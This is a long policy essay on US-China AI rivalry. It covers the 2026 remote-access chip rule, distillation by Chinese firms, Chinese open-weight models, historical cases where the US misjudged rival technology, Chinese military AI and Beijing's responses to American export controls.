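Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying that the rule followed "an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia". The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his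 ties to Megaspeed's former head. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this export control. A public quarrel between the Treasury and Commerce explains the Treasury's role much better than years of research on cloud computing do. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule came out on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi, so any caution that had delayed it was no longer holding it back.

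The scandal doesn't fully explain the rule, because officials are unlikely to have drafted something so technical from scratch in the week after Huang resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that Commerce was finishing the text, and that it could help the department answer its critics. But research alone can't explain why the rule appeared in November 2026, because the idea had been available since 2021 and had produced only one short-lived restriction.

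BIS's announcement includes no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The best public figures are about smuggling instead. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

### Distillation and Chinese models in American companies

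China can also gain from American technology by distilling American models. The White House published a memo on distillation in April 2026, and on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

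Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government saw distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The disagreement affects chip policy. Supporters of chip controls can cite distillation to explain why Chinese models look strong even though the controls are working, while opponents can cite it as proof that the controls miss how China is really catching up.

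In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The three firms can illustrate those motives, but they are too few to show how common the models are across the economy.

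The committees also argued that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited Zhipu's latest model, which an American developer had found comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and the wider access to the capability matters more. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the committees' estimate, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

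The committees compared the models with Huawei's network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about it in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to remove because companies can modify and rename them. The committees recommended building American open-weight alternatives, finding out which Chinese models companies use, sharing information about threats, penalising those who extract American models' capabilities, and working with allies on lasting rules.

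The government has been slow to act on the warnings. Feith complained in June that the administration had responded to distillation only by naming and shaming. The September advisory named more companies but imposed no penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before the Senate, would have the government identify foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities and warn the models' owners. Commerce could also add firms to the Entity List, but in July lawmakers from both parties complained that it had added none for eight months. Zhipu was already on the list when it released the model that alarmed the committees.

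### China's lag in the argument over slowing down

Estimates of China's lag also affect whether American companies think they have time to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

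The proposed wait is nearly as long as the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in early December. If American companies waited 75 days with each generation of models and Chinese companies never waited, a 93-day lead would shrink to 18 days after one generation and disappear in the second. A 180-day lead, which is closer to several of the official American estimates, would shrink to 105 days, then to 30, and disappear in the third generation.

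That arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers would advance at the same speed whatever American ones did. If the official quoted by Reuters is right and they progress mainly by distilling American models, they would have to slow down too, and the lead would shrink much less. Each delay is a greater concern if Chinese laboratories would do nearly as well alone.

Lags between public releases may also be the wrong measure for this decision, because Amodei's wait concerns how a company uses a new model internally. If unreleased models make the true American lead longer than 93 days, American companies could wait longer without losing their lead.

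People who want to slow AI development and people who want to win a race can both support chip controls, because a larger lead in compute gives the first group more time to test models and the second a better chance of staying ahead. Rhodium's projections for 2030 range from three to 17 times as much compute in the United States as in China, and the time available for testing would differ greatly across that range. Selling China large numbers of H200s would reduce the US lead, if Beijing let them in.

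A short lag can support either side too. Someone who fears Chinese dominance may take a three-month lag to mean that the United States can't wait at all, while someone who fears AI itself may conclude that American restraint is of little use unless China joins in. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies took a position closer to the second in July 2026, when they asked the US government in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

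Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit from some of his proposals because it could afford testing more easily than a small firm. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks had also backed the H200 sales, which would have reduced the American lead in compute if China had accepted the chips in large numbers.

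## Military AI programmes justified by a rival's progress

American officials also cite China's progress when they ask for money for military AI. Most of the files behind those requests are closed, so it is hard to tell whether an estimate of China's progress led to a programme or only helped to justify it. Historians can answer that question better for older cases. The United States overestimated Soviet missiles, Soviet computer networks and Japanese AI, and it underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb.

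### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961, with much better evidence, they put the number at 10 to 25. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* states that the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960.

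The analysts knew that the Soviet Union could build the missiles and thought it would want them. They couldn't see whether it was deploying them, but reasoned that it might be, even though they had no firm evidence. Until January 1960 the Pentagon also gave Congress figures for what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would build, and politicians compared these with what the United States planned to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

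The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate, includes a dissent by Air Force intelligence, which expected about 250 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125. The Air Force operated American ICBMs, so it stood to gain from a higher Soviet number. The same estimate put Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union was strong in these shorter-range missiles, but not in the ICBMs that had frightened American voters.

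Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. Those successes were real, so the mistaken forecasts of a missile gap can't account for all the spending. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) concludes that the forecasts contributed to the scare but didn't cause it, which is plausible, although the agency was judging its own work. The build-up continued after the estimate was corrected, and the United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

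### The Soviet cybernetics scare

Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. One of its main ideas is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. The Soviet press denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but scientists revived it after Stalin's death. By 1961 its supporters wanted to run the whole Soviet economy as one feedback system. Regional computer centres would collect production data, and a national network would connect them. In its new programme that year, the Communist Party promised wide use of cybernetics and computers.

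Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) uses archives to trace how Soviet plans for cybernetics alarmed the White House. The CIA set up a special branch on Soviet cybernetics, and John Ford headed its task force. The analysts reported that Soviet policymakers had taken up cybernetics on an unprecedented scale, and that productivity gains might let Moscow disrupt world markets. On 15 October 1962 Ford briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba cut the briefing short.

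Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow a tremendous advantage, and that "we are finished" if Americans continued to neglect the field. He warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole complexes of Soviet industry.

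In November Schlesinger took the matter to the president, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare the two countries' work. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had already written in a letter of 1 November that Soviet work on mathematical planning amounted to no more than American companies were doing for themselves, and that nobody had worked out how to make good use of the data Soviet planners collected. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also took part, recalled that the panel had called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He added that the opposite verdict would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. This account comes from a memoir published in 1991 and makes the panel look good, but Arrow's letter supports it.

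The panel's work ended after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 and Wiesner's resignation, but the CIA's warnings continued. In February 1964 it sent about a hundred people across the government a secret report that mentioned Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net". A report in January 1965 predicted that computer centres would be linked within each region by 1967. In 1966 analysts identified 350 centres that might join the network, although the CIA's report that year also described the growth of Soviet cybernetics as "gradual".

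The Soviet Union never built the network. When Wiesner visited in 1964 to see the results of cybernetics, he found one modern automated factory, which bottled champagne. The Moscow institute responsible for designing the network got its first computer in 1967, a slow machine that it had to install in a local high school because it had no building of its own. Its first "network" connected two computers. The institute's economists asked the defence ministry to share a network the ministry was building, but the ministry refused because it already got all the money it wanted and saw no reason to risk that.

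CIA analysts mistook Soviet scientists' proposals for government commitments. A national computer network would have taken power from the officials who ran the economy, so they delayed it with reviews and reorganisations until the plan failed. The analysts would have learned more by counting working computers than by reading the scientists' books.

It is hard to trace any American funding to the scare over Soviet cybernetics. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created after Sputnik, began to fund AI generously in 1963, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, also worked part-time for Wiesner. But Licklider had already argued in 1960 for closer cooperation between people and computers, and he persuaded the Pentagon by pointing to the needs of military command. The timing and the connection to Wiesner are therefore weak evidence that Soviet cybernetics had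 much influence on the funding. Baltic Worlds even argues that the scare made cybernetics harder to fund by associating it with communism.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for AI. Its engineers chose machines that split a problem among many processors, and logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme meant to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason.

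Many people saw DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), gives a more complicated account, based on interviews and internal documents. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before they finished, and they never got full access to its files.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested a big new programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981. Kahn believed that chips, computer designs and AI software were all ready for major advances, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left talented researchers short of money. Japan happened to be unveiling its plans at the same time. In September 1982, Kahn wrote a proposal asking for about $650 million to $730 million over six years, and he justified the amount by citing competition with Japan.

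The alarm grew in 1983, when the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to dominate AI, another American invention. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one way to respond. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress took the warning seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan. DARPA had asked for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended spending substantially more.

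Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical approach. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, and he admitted using the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

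Other audiences heard different reasons for the programme. Computer researchers heard mainly that it would pay for equipment and basic technology, while military officers heard about a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and software for managing battles. DARPA's official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), begins with "certain critical problems in defense" and the chance to exploit recent advances in computing.

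This evidence suggests that Japan was more useful for winning support for the programme than it was a reason for starting it. Kahn's reasons didn't depend on Japan's announcement, and the Reagan administration was already increasing military spending. The two people most responsible for the plan didn't believe in the threat they described to Congress. However, Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was worried about Japan, as was Michael Dertouzos, who ran a large computer laboratory at MIT. Cooper was also recalling these events after he had retired, and may have wanted to seem shrewd rather than mistaken.

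The way a programme is sold can also affect how much funding it gets. If Congress would have provided only $600 million without the scare over Japan, Japan's project was responsible for the other $400 million, even though it had little influence on Kahn's idea. Roland and Shiman treat Japan as one of four causes, alongside Kahn's technical vision, Reagan's military build-up and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess whether the programme would have happened if any one of them had been missing.

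Japan's Fifth Generation project cost about $400 million and missed many of its goals, according to a New York Times article reprinted by San José State University. DARPA spent about two and a half times that amount on its supposed response. America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though Roland and Shiman partly credit companies and other government programmes.

Strategic Computing didn't produce machine intelligence either. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. It had more success with speech recognition and planning software, and some people said that during the 1991 Gulf War a program for loading military cargo repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI. A programme can be worth having even if officials exaggerated the threat to get it, but the exaggeration may leave it with the wrong goals. Two members of a Pentagon advisory board,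 Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, objected that the plan was based too little on what the armed forces needed. The board reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

### A rival underestimated

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival, so officials cannot safely discount warnings on the strength of these three cases alone. In July 1949, American intelligence gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a first Soviet atomic test and mid-1953 as the most likely one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

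Analysts had based their forecasts largely on how much uranium they thought the Soviet Union could obtain, and their uranium estimates were too low. They also gave too little weight to spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Distillation creates a similar problem for forecasts of Chinese AI, because the time a rival would need to develop something alone is a poor guide to how long it will take when it can learn from another country's results.

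Funding followed quickly. In January 1950 Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. He based that decision on a Soviet test that had already happened, which is much stronger evidence than a forecast.

After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers became too low. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles and bombers that the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the high end of the forecast range exceeded the true number only nine times. Analysts may have overcorrected after their embarrassment in 1961. However, Wohlstetter wanted stronger American forces, and his choice of years matters because a study that began in 1957 would have included the high forecasts of the missile gap.

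### Which errors recur

In all four cases, analysts relied on something they could observe because they couldn't see what they most needed to know.

| Case | What the estimate mainly relied on | What would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Soviet ability to build ICBMs and reasons to want them | The number of finished launchers |
| Soviet cybernetics | Scientists' proposals and Party slogans | The number of working, connected computers |
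| Fifth Generation | Japan's announced goals and budget | Evidence that its designs outperformed ordinary computers |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Estimated uranium supplies | The amount Moscow had learned from spies |

Estimates based on a rival's plans or capacity were usually too high, because rivals often fail to do what they announce or choose not to build what they could. The underestimate was based on a supposed shortage that the Soviet Union found ways around. Research on China's AI uses both kinds of evidence. An analyst who relies on national plans will tend to overestimate China's progress, while one who relies on chip shortages will tend to underestimate it.

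People who stood to gain often spread the overestimates, as the Air Force, Democratic candidates and some computer scientists did. This doesn't prove they were insincere, and Simon's panel gave an answer that went against its members' interests. Comparing the two countries helped correct the overestimates. Arrow calmed the cybernetics scare largely by pointing out that American companies already did similar work. Ford had described only the Soviet side and complained that the United States had no national programme.

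Four famous cases can't show how often such estimates are wrong. Historians write more about spectacular mistakes than about forecasts that were roughly right, and a secret estimate that prevented a bad purchase may never be studied.

### What is known about China's military AI

The Chinese military calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, guide weapons and speed up commanders' decisions. Contract records give a more practical picture than doctrine does. Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET studied records from 2020 and found that military buyers wanted AI mostly for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles. They estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

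A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most, but about three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts weren't traditional military suppliers. Treating a signed contract as evidence of a working weapon repeats the mistake of the CIA analysts who counted possible network nodes.

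For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET read 59 Chinese journal articles in which experts discussed obstacles to military AI. They worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors and networks, the difficulty of testing AI systems, and whether commanders could trust them. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data. The experts' concerns deserve some weight because they had no obvious reason to make their own side look weak to foreigners, although they may have had a reason to make it look weak to the Chinese officials who control research budgets.

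In its annual report to Congress on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with leading American language models during 2024. It expected China's military to use AI in unmanned systems, intelligence gathering and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. CSET found similar uses in the contracts. The finding about the narrowing gap concerns commercial models, however, and is only weak evidence of whether a Chinese brigade can use one.

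The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said the country aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). The stated aim depends partly on how one translates China's 2017 plan. The Cipher Brief also reports that the Chinese military adopted DeepSeek's models to modernise its health care, a military use that sounds less alarming.

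A lag of a few months between models means little on the battlefield, the article argues, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. A simple sum shows why:

date of military use = date the model is available + time the armed forces need to adopt it

If China got a model three months after the United States, but its forces took three years to adopt it and American forces took four, China's forces would be using it nine months earlier. If China's forces took five years, they would be using it 15 months later. The obstacles in Bresnick's study (data, testing and training) therefore matter more to a military planner than a benchmark score.

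### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She justified it by China's advantage in "mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon's annual reports had for several years counted China's navy as the world's largest by number of ships. The research on China behind Replicator was therefore mainly counts of conventional forces, and the case for the programme would have been almost the same if Chinese AI had been much weaker. Hicks also pointed to the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones were destroying expensive equipment.

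The Pentagon put about $500 million towards its Replicator drone programme in 2024 and asked for a similar amount for 2025. By the deadline in August 2025, it had fielded hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Its planners knew fairly accurately how many ships China had, but their estimate of what American factories and purchasing offices could deliver in two years was much less accurate.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the department. According to The Cipher Brief, it held that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. The intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment came out two months later, so it can't have prompted the strategy, although Hegseth's staff had access to earlier assessments and to secret ones. The argument for speed depends heavily on how close China's forces are to using AI well. If they are years away, the Pentagon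 has time to test its own systems properly, and overestimating China's progress could lead it to field unreliable weapons for no gain.

The Pentagon's next step is an Autonomous Warfare Command. DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) that, according to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command is reportedly meant to unite the department's drone efforts. Having several offices buy drones separately would be a problem whatever China's AI could do, and Replicator's missed target justifies the change at least as well as any estimate of China's capabilities.

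The publicly stated reasons for both drone programmes have more to do with the size of China's forces, the war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's own organisation than with studies of Chinese military AI. Secret planning papers could change that judgement, especially one that set the number or type of American drones according to an estimate of how well Chinese forces could use AI to find and attack targets.

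## How China reads and answers American decisions

China's leaders also use research on American AI when they make decisions. State think tanks, ministry institutes and senior scientists provide it, often in documents that outsiders never see. Foreign analysts therefore have to judge what the leaders believe largely from what China does. This is especially hard after an American export control, because China's next step may reflect a long-held aim or simply be a reaction to the control.

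### How research on American AI reaches the leadership

Gregory Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met officials, military researchers and executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he reports that Chinese government bodies routinely translate and circulate American government and think-tank reports on AI, and often cite American security think tanks in their own reports. Officials in Beijing can therefore read the studies that American analysts publish on China's weaknesses.

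Much of the Chinese research comes from institutes attached to ministries. Carnegie Endowment (2023) names the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of the industry ministry, among the think tanks that contribute to AI regulation. Experts also write internal reference reports, or *neican*, for leaders only. According to The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, these can reach decision-makers through think tanks, universities and even news organisations without going through the bureaucracy.

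The Politburo also holds study sessions at which an expert lectures. Gao Wen, a computer scientist, lectured at the October 2018 session on AI. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* shows that Gao was also on the 27-member committee that advises on the 2017 AI plan. State media reported Xi's remarks at the session but didn't publish Gao's lecture. Outsiders can read a similar lecture that Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave to senior legislators that year, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), but it doesn't show whether the legislators believed what they heard.

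Published research is also hard to interpret. *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, explains that Chinese think tanks both advise the government and promote its policies. If a think tank's report matches a later decision, the report may have influenced the decision, or its writers may have known what was coming. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes a speech by Xi as a sign that a group of experts worried about catastrophic AI risks may be influencing the leadership. That is plausible, but Xi could have heard those ideas from someone else.

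Estimates of the American lead may also affect how China regulates AI at home. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese policy moves between control and growth as leaders' view of China's relative capability changes. If so, a Chinese report that exaggerated the American lead could result in looser rules for Chinese companies.

### The American reports of 2016 and the Chinese plan of 2017

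In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI. The following July, China's State Council issued its national AI plan. Allen and Kania (2017), in *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, found the American and Chinese recommendations strikingly similar. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, a supply of skilled people and protection against risks such as job losses. Kania later said in a New York Times article, reprinted in Business Standard as *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, that the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for the Chinese one.

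China's drafters studied foreign AI plans and companies, as Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, told reporters the day after the plan came out. He said they had learned most from the value foreigners placed on talent (State Council Information Office, 2017). But almost any government would put research money and training in an AI plan, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying. A shared error or unusual recommendation would be stronger evidence.

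The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | China issues a three-year AI action plan, and the White House begins a series of public workshops on AI |
| July 2016 | Senior Chinese scientists propose a major national AI programme |
| August 2016 | Tan Tieniu publicly calls for an AI plan covering a decade or more |
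| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first two of its three reports |
| July 2017 | China's State Council issues the national plan |

Li said the leadership had quickly accepted the scientists' July proposal and decided to write a plan. A Chinese official has reason to credit Chinese scientists, but documents from the time support part of the account. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016) records Tan's appeal in August, weeks before the American reports. However, the scientists could have been following the White House's work before it published anything. Its five workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July, and people could watch online. The October report, which Beijing Normal University hosts in Chinese translation, lists the workshops.

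AlphaGo may have influenced the plan more than the White House reports did. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* cites two unnamed professors who had advised the government and said the program's victories played a role in the plan's ambitions. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment". Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" rose most in 2016 after AlphaGo's match against Lee, though they also rose sharply when the first White House report came out. But searches measure public interest, and the professors may not have known what persuaded the leaders.

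The plan also had domestic causes. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes the science ministry as a declining department that could use AI to stay relevant, and the plan gave it a new office to run. On this evidence, AlphaGo and Chinese scientists probably did more than the American reports to prompt the decision to write a plan, while the reports probably influenced some of its contents. A draft from September 2016 that already included the recommendations the plan shares with the reports would rule out that influence.

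### How Chinese analysts describe American aims

Two studies treated the United States as a model as well as a rival. In 2017 researchers from CAICT and the technology company Tencent surveyed other countries' AI strategies in a book that Ding translated. They put the United States under the heading "Defend the lead" and called it the undoubted forerunner in AI research. Jiang, Xiong and Zhang (2020) compared two American research plans with two Chinese white papers to draw lessons for China.

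Chinese military analysts closely followed the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of 2014, which sought to preserve American superiority through new technology. Ding reports that China's military responded by revising its own modernisation plans and investing more in AI. After AlphaGo's victory, it held a workshop on what the match meant for military command. A Chinese think-tank scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on maintaining existing weapons and too little on new kinds. On that view, China could overtake the United States without first matching its aircraft carriers.

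Chinese leaders publicly say the United States imposed the chip controls to hold China back. The day after BIS announced the October 2022 rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of trying to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi spoke of Western "containment, encirclement and suppression". American officials described a narrower aim of protecting national security from Chinese military uses of AI. But Jake Sullivan had publicly called for the largest possible lead, which gave Chinese analysts evidence of the broader motive. Chinese analysts' secret assessments may be more nuanced than leaders' public statements.

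### ZTE and the drive for self-reliance

China began preparing for chip controls more than four years before October 2022. ZTE, then the country's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had broken American sanctions by selling Iran equipment that contained American chip technology. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $1.2 billion fine, then broke the terms of the settlement. In April 2018 the US government barred it from buying American chips. ZTE stopped production and faced bankruptcy until President Trump intervened at Xi's request.

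CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that this episode changed how China's leaders thought about chips. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies that China could get only from foreign suppliers, seven of them related to chips. Tan told legislators that the ZTE ban proved China needed technology under its own control. That November, Xi said foreign protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". A national chip fund that had started with $21 billion in 2014 received another $35 billion in 2019. Chinese companies bought far more chips and machines than they needed, which foreign suppliers called "non-market demand".

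China wanted to replace foreign chips well before the ban on ZTE. A government roadmap from September 2015 set the goal of basically replacing imports in key industries by 2025. The ban seems to have made the goal more urgent and shifted money from profitable products to the parts that foreigners could withhold. CSIS acknowledges that the trade war and sanctions on Huawei also contributed.

A lot of the money was wasted. In the first eight months of 2022, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020. CSIS concluded in 2023 that China's efforts to make chip equipment had achieved relatively little. Later that year Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC, which still relied on foreign machines.

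### Open-weight models

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) link American controls to the growth of open AI in China. They counted how often programmers "forked" software projects, or copied them to modify, before and after major American policy announcements. For every 1,000 projects related to language models, weekly forks rose by about 143 in the Chinese group and 12 in the American group. The difference was largest around controls on computing power.

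The comparison with American programmers helps rule out a worldwide rise in interest as the explanation, but not events that mattered more in China. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek V3 less than four weeks after another set in December 2024. Jin and colleagues describe an association, not proof of cause, and note that China had promoted open source before the chip controls. A causal link is plausible, however, because a developer short of chips can publish its model's weights and let users supply their own computing power.

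### Minerals, foreign chips and the sale of AI companies

China can also withhold materials. In April 2020 Xi said that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. In July 2023 Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned the sale of both metals to the United States. In October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended them when Washington suspended the rule.

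CSIS argued in 2023 that other countries could overcome their dependence on Chinese rare earths by building mines and refineries in a crisis. They can, but building them takes years, and the United States made its concession within weeks.

Beijing has also turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and the Chinese government later held up most H200 imports. Refusing the best available chips is a sacrifice, so it is fairly strong evidence that China is committed to self-reliance.

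The government also wants to keep AI companies under Chinese control. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore. Relocating therefore may not free a company from Chinese rules.

### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

People who disagree about whether the controls worked often rely on different comparisons.

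| Claim | Main evidence | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Controls slowed chipmaking | Huawei's low output of AI chips | Actual output with what SMIC might have made using EUV machines |
| Controls hardly slowed models | Chinese models' high test scores | Chinese models with American ones |
| Controls sped up substitution | Chinese chips' growing share of the home market | China before and after the controls |

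The argument that export controls slowed Chinese chipmaking is fairly strong. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Instead, China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024, at least five times the number of AI chips that American officials expected Huawei to make in 2025. SMIC might not have done that well, since Intel and Samsung fell behind TSMC despite having EUV machines. But SMIC would almost certainly have made more and better chips with them.

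AI Frontiers also concludes that the controls haven't seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, because their scores are close to those of American ones. But measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing Chinese models with how good they would have been without the controls. If they trail American models by four months today, they might have trailed by one month, or still by four, if their developers had been free to buy any chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls had some effect.

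Shortages may have done more to limit how many people could use the models. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked computing power. But media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, so poor management may be part of the problem.

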